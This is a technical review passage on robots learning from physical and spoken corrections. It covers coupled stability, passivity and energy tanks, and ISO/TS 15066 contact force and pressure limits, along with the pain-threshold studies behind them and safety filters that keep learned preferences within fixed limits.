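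The gate is 1 when the rule applies and 0 otherwise, and λ sets the weight on task progress. For the mug, the gate is 1 during placement, and the cost rises with tilt. The system checks each program against all the recorded corrections of the same kind. When the robot runs, the large model generates several possible movements, and the system predicts their results and picks the one with the lowest cost.

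With five to eight corrections per task, the robot averaged 61.0% progress on real tasks, compared with 35.1% for the next-best method. The rules also worked with new objects, positions and scenes without further corrections. Because each rule is a short program, an engineer can read it and notice if it refers to the wrong object.

The system can still only choose among movements that the large model proposes, so it can't teach the robot an entirely new skill. It also sets the threshold for each rule at the mildest violation recorded just before anyone stepped in. If a nervous user intervenes early even once, the robot may start avoiding movements that nobody minds.

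There is still little evidence on how large models learn from pushes. People corrected the force-sensing version of π0.5 by remote control, and in *OopsieRecover* they took over the robot instead of nudging it.

### Saying what a push meant

Speech can also help when the robot has a list of known features. In *QuickLAP* (2025), Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues combine a physical correction with whatever the person says at the same time. One language model picks out the features that the words refer to. Another suggests how much each weight should change and how confident the robot should be in that suggestion. For each relevant feature, the update amounts to

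new weight = old weight + (1 − c) × (change suggested by the push) + c × (change suggested by the words)

where c is between 0 and 1 and rises with confidence in the words. Weights for other features barely move.

In the earlier example, a push lowered the cup by 0.30 and accidentally tilted it by 0.10. Suppose the person also says "keep it lower", the language model outputs a suggested change of −0.50 to the weight on height, and c is 0.5. With a learning rate of 1, the weight on height falls from 0 to −0.40. Because the person mentioned only height, the weight on tilt stays at about −0.50 despite the accidental tilt.

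In a simulated arm task, combining speech with corrections cut the error in the learned weights from 0.102 to 0.044. Using only the language models' suggestions did just as well (0.043), although those models also received a description of the physical correction. The correction mattered more in a driving simulator, where 15 non-experts steered a car while talking to it. They said things like "move to the right lane", which don't correspond to any one feature, and learning from both speech and steering was more accurate than learning from either alone.

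The 12 people who corrected a real robot arm in these studies used a SpaceMouse, and nobody pushed an arm directly. Recording and interpreting each remark took roughly three to six seconds, so with this setup the robot would often learn what a push meant only after the push was over. Speech also can't help much if the feature someone names isn't on the list.

### Keeping old skills and undoing bad lessons

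Training a network on new data can make it worse at what it could already do, a problem known as *catastrophic forgetting*. When Xu and colleagues trained the original policy directly on the corrections, its success rate fell by an average of 30 percentage points with the books and 15 with the belt. Retraining it from scratch on the demonstrations and corrections together was safer but changed little, because the demonstrations greatly outnumbered the corrections.

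This is the main reason to freeze the policy and put corrections in a separate network. *FlowCorrect* (2026) does this with a module that activates only when needed, and with Singh and colleagues' method, the robot follows its original policy exactly whenever the classifier is off. But freezing the policy doesn't protect the robot from a bad correction network. When Xu and colleagues updated their correction network in several small steps instead of once at the end, people had to push harder and harder to correct the robot, and the final version failed every time.

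A household may also want to undo what one person taught the robot. Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *Who Taught the Robot That?*, studied this with simulated users who took turns correcting a policy. When users made corrections by taking over completely, the researchers could remove one user's influence by retraining on everyone else's sessions in the original order. Retraining on those same sessions all at once produced a different policy, because the order of training mattered.

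When users only nudged the robot, none of the methods fully worked. If a nudge moves the robot 30% of the way towards what the user wants, the recorded action is still 70% the robot's own, including habits it learned from other people. Subtracting the robot's share helped, but the removed user had also changed the situations in which everyone else corrected the robot.

The problem disappeared when every simulated user corrected the original policy instead of the latest one. Collecting all the corrections before a single update, as Xu and colleagues recommend for stability, should therefore also make one person's influence easier to remove. However, people then have to correct mistakes that someone else has already corrected.

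## Keeping person and robot stable while the robot learns

A robot's controller often applies what the robot has learned while the person is still holding the arm. A new objective changes the planned path, and some robots also learn how stiffly to follow it. A change in path or stiffness can make the arm shake or lurch, even when what the robot learned is correct.

### Why two stable systems can shake together

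A robot arm that is steady on its own can start to shake when someone takes hold of it, usually because its response is delayed. The robot needs time to measure a force, filter out the noise and drive its motors, so it responds to where the hand was a moment ago.

Suppose an admittance-controlled arm imitates an object with a mass of 2 kilograms and a damping of 30 newton-seconds per metre, and responds to force 20 milliseconds late. A person tries to hold the gripper still, so their hand acts like a spring. When the gripper drifts to one side, the hand pulls it back. On the way back, the robot is still responding to the stronger pull of 20 milliseconds earlier, so it moves too fast and overshoots. On the way out, it responds to a pull that is too weak. Each swing gains a little energy, roughly as if the arm had an extra damping of

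−(stiffness of the hand) × delay

With a relaxed hand, whose stiffness is 300 newtons per metre, this comes to −6, which the robot's damping of 30 easily outweighs. If the person tenses their arm and the stiffness rises to 2,000 newtons per metre, the figure falls to −40. The total damping is then negative, and the arm swings between four and five times a second, going further each time.

People tend to tense up further when the shaking starts, although letting go would end it. *A Reactive performance-based Shared Control Framework for Assistive Robotic Manipulators* (2023) describes this tensing as bad for an admittance controller.

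A hard surface has the same effect as a person's tensed arm. If someone guides the gripper onto a table, the table acts as a far stiffer spring than any hand, and a robot arm that was steady in the air can start to chatter against it.

### Passivity and coupled stability

Engineers don't know in advance how stiff a person's arm will be. They can estimate a range and design for that, as *Towards Collaborative Drilling with a Cobot Using Admittance Controller* describes, or they can make the robot passive, which requires no model of the person's arm. A robot is passive if, at every moment and for every possible push,

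energy stored now − energy stored at the start ≤ energy the person has put in

The energy put in is force times velocity, added up over time. An ideal spring and damper with fixed settings and a fixed planned position pass this test because they can't return more energy than someone put in.

The classic result is that a passive robot joined to a passive partner stays stable. Khong and van der Schaft (2017), in *Converse passivity theorems*, credit Colgate and Hogan with proving a version for simple linear systems in 1988, and extend it to nonlinear ones. In the version closest to robotics, the robot is stable with every passive partner if and only if it is *output strictly passive*, meaning that it also dissipates energy whenever it moves, at a rate at least proportional to its squared velocity. "Stable" means that a limited outside disturbance produces a limited motion.

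The theorem assumes that the partner is passive, but people have muscles and can add energy. *Compliance while resisting* (2025) meets this condition by modelling the person as a mass and a damper. Contact can still remain stable with an active partner if the robot dissipates more energy than the partner generates (*Learning passive policies with virtual energy tanks in robotics*, 2023).

The theorem also assumes that the robot's behaviour doesn't change over time, but a learning robot's does. Only half of the proof needs this assumption. A learning robot that stays strictly passive through every change is still stable with any passive partner. But if it fails the test, the theorem no longer proves that some partner would make it shake.

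For a linear robot, passivity means that its velocity is never more than a quarter of a cycle ahead of or behind the force. The arm with the 20-millisecond delay exceeds this limit above about 4 hertz, which is why a tensed hand can make it shake at about that rate.

### How learning adds energy

The imaginary spring in an impedance controller stores energy just as a real one would:

stored energy = ½ × stiffness × displacement²

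Suppose someone is holding the arm 0.10 metres from its planned path when the robot raises its stiffness from 200 to 800 newtons per metre. The stored energy rises from 1 joule to 4. The person hasn't moved, so the extra 3 joules come from the controller. The force on their hand also rises, from 20 newtons to 80.

Replanning can add even more energy. If the stiffness stays at 400 newtons per metre and the planned path moves 0.20 metres away from the hand, the spring stores 8 joules. If the person then lets go, that energy can accelerate an arm with an effective mass of 4 kilograms to 2 metres per second, ignoring damping. With just enough damping to prevent overshoot, the arm would still reach about 0.7 metres per second.

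When the robot learns correctly from a push, it usually moves its path towards the hand, which relaxes the spring. If it misinterprets the push, or learns too much from it and moves the path past the hand, it can injure someone before the mistake spoils the task.

Energy can build up even when the robot isn't learning. If a person holds the arm back while the planned motion continues, the spring keeps stretching. *Compliant Non-Prehensile Pushing Manipulation* (2026) warns that the energy in a blocked robot can grow without limit.

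### Limiting how fast the robot changes

The simplest remedy is to make changes slowly. For stiffness, Mühlbauer, Werner and colleagues (2026), in *Passive Variable Impedance for Shared Control*, limit the power that goes into the spring to the power that the damper removes. In one direction, the rule is

½ × (rate of change of stiffness) × displacement² ≤ damping × velocity²

where velocity is measured relative to the planned path. With a damping of 80 newton-seconds per metre, a displacement of 0.10 metres and a speed of 0.10 metres per second, the stiffness may rise by 160 newtons per metre each second. Going from 200 to 800 would take nearly four seconds. If the arm is still, the stiffness can't rise at all.

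Mühlbauer and colleagues saw this when they commanded a jump in stiffness while their robot was pressing on a hard surface. The command had no effect until the robot began to move again two seconds later. Over ten repetitions, changes in stiffness added an average of 1.75 joules without the limit and about 0.015 joules with it. They attribute most of the remaining energy to sensor noise.

However, this rule doesn't cover replanning. Mühlbauer and colleagues count the energy from a moving target as legitimate input, so their robot can pass the test even while its target moves away from a blocked gripper and stretches the spring. A robot that revises its objective therefore needs a separate limit on its path.

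Limiting the path's speed gives the person time to notice and move with the arm, but if they hold still, the spring eventually stores just as much energy. Only a limit on how far the spring can stretch prevents this. At 400 newtons per metre, a limit of 7 centimetres keeps the stored energy to about 1 joule. Even that isn't negligible, since Mühlbauer and colleagues calculate that 1 joule can move a 5-kilogram arm at more than 0.6 metres per second.

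Changing the robot's path slowly can also cause it to learn the wrong thing. The person keeps pushing until the path has changed enough, and the basic update treats a longer push as more evidence. The robot should therefore stop learning from a push while its path is still catching up with what it has already learned.

### Adding damping

Damping removes energy from motion, either as heat or electronically. In the shaking example, raising the arm's damping from 30 to 60 newton-seconds per metre would more than cancel the −40 from the tensed hand. More damping doesn't always help, though. *Towards Collaborative Drilling with a Cobot Using Admittance Controller* cites evidence that high damping can make a system non-passive under some conditions.

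More commonly, the arm becomes tiring to correct. Moving it at 0.2 metres per second now takes 12 newtons instead of 6 throughout the correction. Someone who is weak or tired may give up before the robot has learned anything.

Damping also changes the force that the learner receives. The basic method bends the path in proportion to that force, so if damping doubles the force needed for a hand movement, the same movement bends the path twice as much, as if the learning rate had doubled.

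Stiffness creates the same ambiguity. Cheng, Eden and colleagues (2024), in *Interacting humans and robots can improve sensory prediction by adapting their viscoelasticity*, estimate where a shared target is from the torque between a person and a robot:

estimated target = target the robot senses + torque / robot's stiffness

A torque of 2 newton-metres shifts the estimate by about 3 degrees when the robot's stiffness is 41 newton-metres per radian, but by 13 degrees when it is 8.7. The learner therefore needs the arm's current stiffness and damping as well as the force, to distinguish a strong preference from the arm's resistance to being moved.

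In *Passivity-Guaranteed Variable Impedance and Compliance Control via Online Parameter Optimization*, Dinc, Daş and colleagues (2026) avoid the extra damping with a controller that reduces the mass the arm imitates while its stiffness rises. A lighter object moving at the same speed has less kinetic energy, and the difference supplies the energy needed to increase the stiffness. On a Kinova arm, the stiffness followed a wave between 400 and 600 newtons per metre while a person pushed the gripper. The method needs a force sensor and an accurate model of the arm's masses. It also can't stiffen a displaced arm that is at rest relative to its path, because such an arm has no kinetic energy to use.

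### Energy tanks

An *energy tank* is a number in the controller's memory that records how much energy the controller may still add to the robot. Damping fills the tank, and changes that add energy drain it. The robot can therefore save the energy it dissipates now and use it to stiffen later, when it is standing still.

Talignani Landi, Ferraguti and colleagues (2017), in *Admittance Control Parameter Adaptation for Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, write the tank as

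T = ½z²

dz/dt = (φ × P_damping − γ × P_change) / z

which gives

dT/dt = φ × P_damping − γ × P_change

T is the energy in the tank, and z is the variable the controller stores. P_damping is the power the damper removes, and P_change is the power a change of settings requires. For stiffness, P_change is ½ × (rate of change of stiffness) × displacement². The switch φ is 1 until the tank reaches its upper limit and 0 after that. The switch γ is 1 when a change requires energy. When a change releases energy, γ equals φ, so a full tank takes in no more energy.

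Talignani Landi and colleagues started their tank at 2 joules and didn't let it fall below 0.1. With those limits, the tank could supply only 1.9 of the 3 joules that the robot in the earlier example needs for its jump in stiffness. Without refilling, the robot's stiffness would rise from 200 to only 580 newtons per metre.

What happens when the tank is empty depends on what it controls. If it pays only for changes, the robot keeps its current settings and carries on. In the general form that Califano, Rashad and colleagues (2022), in *On the use of energy tanks for robotic systems*, describe, the tank pays for the whole control action, and the robot multiplies that action by

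α = 1 if T ≥ ε, or if T < ε and the tank is filling

α = 0 otherwise

where ε is a small reserve. An empty tank therefore disconnects the controller, perhaps halfway through a task, until energy flows in or a higher-level program grants more. The forces that hold up the arm and its load should stay outside this switch, or the coffee will fall.

The switch can also cause shaking. When Mühlbauer and colleagues tested a 1-joule tank, a person's pushing emptied it, and the spring turned on and off at high frequency. Califano and colleagues describe smoother switches that avoid this.

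A full tank, by contrast, can let the arm jump. This happened when Mühlbauer and colleagues activated their robot, because the tank already held enough energy to apply the new stiffness at once. A larger tank would reduce chatter but allow a bigger jump. Five joules, the limit Talignani Landi and colleagues used, is enough to move a 4-kilogram arm at about 1.6 metres per second. *Passivity-Centric Safe Reinforcement Learning for Contact-Rich Robotic Tasks* (2025) therefore limits both how much energy the tank holds and how fast energy can leave it.

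Despite these problems, tanks suit robots that run neural networks. The controller only has to measure the power of each action, so an engineer can put a tank between a learned policy and the motors without understanding the policy. The energy budget is hard to choose, because too small a budget stops the task and too large a one may mean the limit never takes effect.

### Detecting the shaking

A robot can also stay light and easy to move until it starts to shake. Talignani Landi and colleagues detect this by comparing the measured force with the force that the imitated object's motion should need:

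mismatch = |force − mass × acceleration − damping × velocity|

When someone tenses their arm and the robot begins to oscillate, its motion differs more and more from that of the object it is imitating. On a KUKA arm, the detector averaged this mismatch over 30 milliseconds to avoid false alarms and took 0.165 seconds on average to respond. The controller then made the imitated object heavier, and in one experiment also increased its damping. The robot settled 0.3 to 0.4 seconds after the oscillation began.

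Extra mass also adds energy to a moving arm, so the controller has to offset that energy. With a damping of 5 newton-seconds per metre and no tank, the mass could grow by at most 0.03 kilograms in each 3-millisecond step. With the tank, the researchers allowed up to 1.5 kilograms.

They write that the arm settles before the user can feel the instability. That seems optimistic, since 0.3 seconds is long enough for a full swing at 4 hertz. They chose the detection threshold by trial and left for future work how to make the arm light again once the person relaxes. A learning robot should discard the forces it records while the detector is on, because they come from the shaking and are weak evidence of how the person wants the task done.

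### Fixed and adaptive control with people

Cheng and colleagues compared a fixed, stiff robot with an adaptive one in an experiment with 12 people. Each person turned a handle with their wrist to follow a moving target, and a virtual elastic band linked their handle to one that the robot turned. The researchers gave the robot either the true target or one that was about 7 degrees off. The person saw either a clear disc or a blurry cloud of dots. The fixed robot always had a stiffness of 40.93 newton-metres per radian, while the adaptive robot used a value calculated for each condition:

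| Robot's information | Person's view | Adaptive robot's stiffness (N·m/rad) | Result compared with the fixed robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Clear | 29.12 | No significant difference |
| Accurate | Blurry | 40.93 | No significant difference |
| Wrong | Clear | 8.74 | Less effort, similar tracking error |
| Wrong | Blurry | 11.20 | Lower combined cost of error and effort |

Adapting helped only when the robot's information was poor. In that case, the stiff robot pulled people towards the wrong place and they had to push against it, while the softer one let them lead. The robot's tracking error also fell, by about 2.1 degrees when the person had a clear view and 1.5 degrees when they didn't. This suggests a robot should be soft while its estimate of what the person wants is uncertain, and stiffen as the estimate becomes more certain.

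But the experiment didn't test whether stiffening is stable. The researchers gave the robot the noise level of each side's information, and the robot's stiffness stayed constant within each trial, so the stiffness never changed while someone was pulling on the robot.

Adapting to the person's stiffness carries a more direct risk. *Adaptive Compliance Shaping with Human Impedance Estimation* (2019) compared a controller that estimated the person's stiffness with a fixed controller designed for a range of stiffnesses. The adaptive controller vibrated less after a sudden push and reached its target torque sooner, but the system became unstable when the estimate was wrong. For a robot that strangers will push, the fixed controller is the better starting point, and any adaptation should stay within limits that are safe even if the estimate is wrong.

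### What a stability proof leaves out

A proof covers only the motion and forces it models. Dinc and colleagues prove passivity for forces at the gripper, but their proof doesn't cover the elbow motion a seven-joint arm can make while its gripper stays still, and people do push robots' elbows. Proofs also tend to assume that the controller acts continuously, while real controllers act in steps and rely on noisy sensors.

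A robot proven to be passive can still be unsafe. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026) explain in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* that it can hold a large amount of energy and release it in a fraction of a second, and they call the belief that passivity guarantees safety a common misconception.

Slow contact can injure people too. Suppose the arm learns to carry the cup lower, comes down gently on a hand resting on the table, and stops there, pressing with a steady 80 newtons. The robot is stable because nothing is shaking, and passive because nothing is moving and so no energy flows in either direction. The hand is still trapped, and preventing that requires limiting the force itself.

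## Limiting the force and pressure of contact

The usual limits on contact force and pressure for industrial robots come from ISO/TS 15066, the 2016 specification for collaborative robots. A steady 80 newtons on a trapped hand is within these limits if the surface pressing on it is broad and smooth. If the same force comes through an edge with an area of 0.2 square centimetres, the pressure is about twice the permitted level. According to Zanella and colleagues, ISO carried the limits over unchanged into ISO 10218-2, its 2025 standard for industrial robot installations.

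### Bumps and clamps

When a moving robot arm bumps into someone's hand in open space, the hand recoils and the force soon drops. A hand resting on a table can't recoil, so the arm clamps it and keeps pressing until the arm stops or backs away. ISO calls the first kind of contact *transient* and the second *quasi-static*.

People tolerate more force for a moment than they do for longer. The limits for most of the body, but not the face or skull, are therefore twice as high during the first half second of contact. On the back of the hand, the limit is 280 newtons at first and 140 after that.

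Clamping usually begins with an impact. DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), a guide from Germany's statutory accident insurers, applies the higher limit to the initial peak and the lower limit to the force that remains. It advises designers to lay out the workspace so that a robot can clamp only hands and arms. It also requires a way for trapped people to free themselves, such as a switch that releases the brakes. Because robots sometimes misclassify clamping as a brief impact, designers should assume clamping wherever a person could be trapped against something.

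### Why force and pressure have separate limits

Pressure is force divided by contact area. The tip of a screwdriver can break the skin with very little force because its area is so small. A padded arm may produce hardly any pressure and still damage deeper tissue or knock someone over, so DGUV limits total force as well as pressure. DGUV (2019) suggests that pain begins when combined nerve signals pass a threshold, whether they are a few strong signals from an edge or many weak ones from a broad surface.

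Every contact has to meet both the force limit and the pressure limit. On the back of the non-dominant hand, these are 140 newtons and 190 newtons per square centimetre, so the pressure limit is stricter for contact areas smaller than about 0.74 square centimetres.

The limits vary over the body because places differ in their mix of skin, fat, muscle and bone, and in how densely nerve endings are packed. Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi (2023), in *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066*, reproduce the specification's force limits, tissue stiffness and masses, and DGUV lists the pressures:

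| Body region | Clamping force (N) | Clamping pressure (N/cm²) | Tissue stiffness (N/mm) | Effective mass (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 65 | 110 | 75 | 4.4 |
| Chest | 140 | 120–170 | 25 | 40 |
| Abdomen | 110 | 140 | 10 | 40 |
| Hands and fingers | 140 | 190–300 | 75 | 0.6 |
| Thighs and knees | 220 | 220–250 | 50 | 75 |

The *effective mass* is the mass that an impact has to set in motion. For the thigh, it is the mass of the whole person, because a standing person can't pull their leg back in time.

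### From a force limit to a speed limit

ISO/TS 15066 simplifies a collision to two masses, the robot and the body part, with a spring between them to represent the tissue. The spring is most compressed when both masses are moving at the same speed. By then it has absorbed this much energy:

½ × reduced mass × (relative speed)²

where

reduced mass = 1 / (1/robot's effective mass + 1/body part's effective mass)

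A spring under a force F stores F² / (2 × stiffness). Setting the two energies equal gives

peak force = relative speed × √(reduced mass × tissue stiffness)

The specification's derivation assumes that the robot and the body part don't bounce off each other. Zanella and colleagues show that this assumption is unnecessary because the force peaks before any bounce.

For example, a Franka arm with no gripper or load has an effective mass of about 5.5 kilograms under ISO's rule, which adds half the mass of the moving parts to the load. The hand has an effective mass of 0.6 kilograms and a stiffness of 75,000 newtons per metre. If it is free to recoil,

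reduced mass = 1 / (1/5.5 + 1/0.6) = 0.54 kg

highest speed = 280 / √(0.54 × 75,000) = 1.39 m/s

If the hand is flat on a table, Zanella and colleagues treat its mass as infinite, so the reduced mass is the robot's full 5.5 kilograms. With the lower limit of 140 newtons, the highest speed allowed is 0.22 metres per second.

The same calculation shows the effect of a heavier load or a sharper tool:

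| | Free hand | Clamped hand |
|---|---|---|
| Bare arm, blunt contact | 1.39 m/s | 0.22 m/s |
| With a 3 kg load | 1.37 m/s | 0.18 m/s |
| With an edge of 0.1 cm² | 0.19 m/s | 0.03 m/s |

The load hardly matters when the hand is free, because the arm is already so much heavier than the hand that it knocks the hand aside. The load matters more for a heavy body part such as a free chest, where the same load lowers the speed limit from 0.81 to 0.67 metres per second.

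The edge matters far more, because the pressure limit now allows only 19 newtons on a clamped hand. Zanella and colleagues point out that the permitted speed rises in proportion to contact area, but this holds only while the pressure limit is stricter than the force limit. For a hand, the force limit already applies at 1 square centimetre, and a larger surface doesn't raise it.

The formula covers only the impact. An impedance-controlled arm with a stiffness of 2,000 newtons per metre will press on a trapped hand with 200 newtons if its planned path continues 10 centimetres past the hand, even if the arm was moving slowly when it made contact. The robot therefore needs a separate limit on its steady force.

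A robot's effective mass also depends on its posture and on the direction of the impact:

1 / effective mass = uᵀ J M⁻¹ Jᵀ u

Here u is the direction, M describes how the arm's mass resists motion at each joint, and J converts joint speeds into the speed of the contact point. ISO's simpler rule usually overestimates the mass, which makes the robot slower than it needs to be. In some postures it underestimates the mass, so the permitted speed is too high.

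Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi use impedance control to make the arm behave as if it were lighter, which raised the permitted speed in simulation. Relying on this is risky in a hard collision, which can be half over before the robot senses it, as in the crash-dummy test described earlier. Choosing a posture with a low effective mass is safer because it works before the robot senses the contact.

### The people behind the numbers

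The pressure limits come from a study at the University of Mainz. Researchers pressed a small metal block against 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults until the pressure began to hurt. According to DGUV, each limit is the third quartile of the results, so about three quarters of the participants felt pain at or below it. A robot that keeps to the limits can therefore still hurt most people slightly.

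The force limits have weaker support. They come from a review of 180 publications and aim to prevent minor injuries. Behrens, Pliske and colleagues (2022), in *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions*, set out to replace them with measurements from 112 healthy people of working age. They clamped parts of the body with a hand-cranked rod and struck them with a pendulum, increasing the force until it caused slight pain. The limits they propose are also third quartiles:

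| Force limit (N) | Clamping, ISO | Clamping, proposed | Impact, ISO | Impact, proposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face (jaw muscle) | 65 | 40 | 65 | 70 |
| Breastbone | 140 | 80 | 280 | 110 |
| Abdomen | 110 | 60 | 220 | 90 |
| Back of the hand | 140 | 150 | 280 | 250 |
| Thigh | 220 | 140 | 440 | 200 |

Compared with the proposed limits, ISO's look about right for the hand and much too high for the trunk. However, the proposed limits are meant to prevent pain and ISO's to prevent injury, and none of the tests caused even a slight injury. The results were fairly consistent with the rule that people can tolerate twice as much force in an impact as in sustained contact. With a blunt surface, the ratio averaged 1.8 but ranged from 1.1 to 2.7.

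The study also casts doubt on the Mainz pressures. Behrens and colleagues repeated the Mainz test with 11 people and got far lower values. For the abdomen, 90% of people felt pain by 49 newtons per square centimetre, compared with 335 in the Mainz data. A pressure of 335 newtons per square centimetre should have required a force of roughly 335 newtons, but the Mainz researchers reported 36. The group was small, but Park, Han and colleagues tested 90 Korean men in *Assessment of pressure pain thresholds in collisions with collaborative robots* (2019) and got results much closer to the lower values. The Mainz figures for soft parts of the body are therefore probably too high. According to DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements*, its researchers have submitted newer results for the next revision of the standards.

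All these studies tested healthy people, and several tested only men. *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety* (Han, Park and colleagues, 2024) recruited 37 men aged 19 to 32 and excluded anyone with diabetes, high blood pressure or a muscle or bone disorder. *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds* (Han, Park and colleagues, 2022) tested 40 healthy men.

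Safe limits differ greatly between men and women at some places on the body. The limits proposed by Behrens and colleagues assume a workforce that is 70% male. With their model, the clamping limit for the breastbone would fall from 80 newtons to about 51 for a group of women.

ISO's contact limits are a poor guide for children, frail older people and patients. A child's face may be at the height of an adult's chest, where ISO permits an impact four times as strong as on the face. Contact may injure fragile skin or bone before it hurts, and someone with nerve damage may not feel the pain that would make them pull away. ISO (2025) excludes medical, healthcare and household uses from the standard.

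### Injuries from edges and points

Researchers can't ethically cut volunteers, so they use animal tissue to study sharp contact. In *Towards Safe Robot Use with Edged or Pointed Objects*, Kirschner, Micheler and colleagues (2024) ran 351 drop tests on toes from pigs' feet and 117 on chicken drumsticks, using metal wedges, corners and thin sheets. They varied the mass from 0.5 to 8 kilograms and the speed from 0.2 to 2 metres per second, then examined the skin, muscle and bone.

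*A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) reports that ISO's pressure limits were too high to prevent skin damage from sharp edges in clamping contact. The 0.03 metres per second calculated above may therefore still be too fast. The paper also reports that serious skin injuries began at speeds 5 to 20 times higher in free contact than in clamping contact.

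Neither pig nor bird tissue is quite like a human hand, because slaughterhouses heat-treat pigs' skin, which toughens it, and birds have hollow bones. *Energy-Based Injury Protection Database* (2026) extends the pig-tissue tests to shearing contact, in which an edge drags across the skin.

### Are the limits too strict or too loose?

For blunt contact, Behrens and colleagues worry that pain-based limits will make robots too slow to be useful. Early studies suggest that bruising and swelling begin at about three times the force that first causes pain, so they want a debate about allowing more force. Zanella and colleagues reply that there is little good data on mild injuries, since most of the data comes from corpses, crash-test dummies and accident reconstructions. Until there is better data, pain is the safer basis for limits, especially for a robot that touches people every day.

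The limits look too loose for clamping. ISO/TS 15066 lowers the permitted force for a clamp but keeps the same effective mass for the body part, as though the part could still recoil. For the clamped hand in the example, this would allow a speed of 0.70 metres per second instead of 0.22. Zanella and colleagues found the largest differences for the neck, arms and hands, which are light, so being free to move protects them most.

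The wording of ISO/TS 15066 is also ambiguous. *ISO/TS 15066: How Different Interpretations Affect Risk Assessment* (2022) describes four ways to read the rules for a brief impact on a clamped body part, each giving different results. If the engineer allows 280 newtons for the initial peak, as DGUV does, the speed limit for a robot hitting a clamped hand doubles to 0.44 metres per second.

A robot that can't tell which part of the body it might hit has to assume that it could clamp someone's face, which limits the Franka arm to 0.10 metres per second. Zanella and colleagues calculate that the arm could move more than ten times faster if it could reliably rule out both hitting the face and clamping any part of the body. They acknowledge that such sensing is still immature and that many small firms prefer a simpler system. DGUV's cheaper alternative is to keep people's heads out of the robot's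 reach.

None of these limits covers the cumulative effect of long contact. A robot that guides someone's arm for an hour could strain a joint while staying within every limit.

### Keeping learned preferences within the limits

Suppose someone keeps pushing the coffee arm along because it is slow, and the robot learns to put more weight on speed. If the speed limit is only a penalty in the objective, breaking the limit can now score higher than keeping to it. For example, suppose breaking the limit saves 3 seconds and carries a 10-point penalty. When each second saved is worth 2 points, the robot would gain 6 points by speeding and lose 10, so it stays within the limit. When each second is worth 4 points, it would gain 12 and lose 10, so it breaks the limit.

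The limit should instead be a *constraint*, which rules out a trajectory altogether:

choose the trajectory with the highest score, provided that speed ≤ limit at every point

Learning can change the score but not the limit on force or pressure. The same approach can keep the robot a minimum distance from people, even if someone's corrections teach it to pass closer.

A planner can't foresee everything, because people move after the robot has made its plan. Many learned policies also have no planner to constrain. A *safety filter* solves both problems by checking each command on its way to the motors:

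choose the command closest to the learned one, provided that the limit holds

Many filters use a *control barrier function*, which restricts the robot more as it approaches the limit. For speed, a simple version is

acceleration ≤ γ × (speed limit − current speed)

With γ at 10 per second and a speed limit of 0.22 metres per second, an arm moving at 0.12 metres per second may accelerate at up to 1 metre per second squared. At 0.20 metres per second it may accelerate at only 0.2 metres per second squared, and at 0.22 metres per second not at all.

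How well the filter works depends on the limit it receives. If the arm is moving at 1 metre per second when someone puts a hand on the table, the limit drops to 0.22 metres per second and the formula requires the arm to brake at 7.8 metres per second squared. The motors may not be able to brake that hard, so the robot has to slow down before it reaches places where it could trap someone.

A filter can limit energy instead of speed. *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint* (2023) bases its energy budget on what the tissue can absorb, F² / (2 × stiffness). For a clamped hand this is only 0.13 joules, while a 5-joule tank of the kind used for stability holds nearly 40 times as much. Zanella and colleagues explain that this controller can change its budget according to the nearest body part and also counts the energy a person adds by pushing.

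Filters can distort what the robot learns. If the filter holds the arm at its limit while the person keeps pushing for more speed, the weight on speed will keep rising with no visible effect. When the person steps back and the limit rises, the arm may suddenly move much faster than anyone wanted. The robot should therefore stop learning about speed while the filter is holding the arm back.

A learned preference for gentle motion can't replace a fixed limit. DGUV tells testers to ignore any limit on force or speed that isn't an official safety function and to assume the worst case. A robot that has learned to move slowly should still pass its tests at the highest speed its fixed limits allow.

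### Limits for one person

People's pain thresholds vary so much that one limit can't suit everyone. When Behrens and colleagues pressed a blunt surface against the back of people's hands, pain began at 114 newtons on average, with a standard deviation of 50. A robot could in principle learn a person's limit from corrections, for example by pressing more gently after they push its hand away. In the correction studies described so far, robots learned objectives, features or movements, and none of the studies tested a contact limit learned this way.

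Such a limit should only ever make the fixed one stricter:

limit in use = the smaller of the fixed limit and the personal limit

If someone pushes a massage robot away when it presses with 30 newtons, the robot could set their limit at 25 newtons. If they later pull it closer, the limit could rise again, but never above a fixed maximum. The maximum is needed because too much force can cause an injury, whereas too little only makes the massage disappointing. Corrections are also weak evidence that more force is safe, since people who are numb, afraid or unable to reach the robot may not object, and the robot might be touching someone other than the person correcting it.

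A lower force limit isn't always safer. If a robot holding someone up suddenly reduces its force, the person may fall. Before starting such a task, the robot should check that it can give enough support within the person's limit, and decline if it can't.

### A humanoid with adjustable force limits

Lu, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *GentleHumanoid*, trained a Unitree G1 humanoid to hug people, shake their hands and help them stand up. The user can set its force limit between 5 and 15 newtons, but the robot doesn't learn this limit from corrections.

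They designed the policy to behave as if springs pulled the robot's shoulders, elbows and hands towards a target movement. If the pull at any of these points exceeds the limit, they scale it down:

limited force = force × the smaller of 1 and (limit / size of the force)

During training in simulation, virtual springs pushed and pulled on the robot's upper body. The policy received the current force limit as an input and earned a reward for moving as springs held to that limit would. Lu and colleagues took the directions of the pushes from recordings of human movement, so that the shoulder, elbow and hand would give way together.

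The researchers then pushed the real robot's wrist with a force gauge. The peak force needed to move it was 24.6 newtons under an ordinary motion-tracking policy and 51.1 newtons under a policy trained to withstand strong forces. With GentleHumanoid's limit set to 10 newtons, the wrist yielded at around that force in different postures. GentleHumanoid also kept forces steady when the robot hugged a mannequin fitted with pressure sensors, even when the mannequin was out of position. With the other two policies, the forces were higher or the robot couldn't sustain the hug. The handshakes and help with standing up were demonstrations, without comparable force measurements.

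Lu and colleagues chose the range to stay well below ISO's limits. In their worst case, 15 newtons on a quarter of a square centimetre is 60 newtons per square centimetre, which is half of ISO's lowest limit for the chest but above the 50 that Behrens and colleagues propose. In an ordinary hug, the contact area is around 16 square centimetres and the pressure is below 1, so the worst case matters only if something hard or narrow is in the way.

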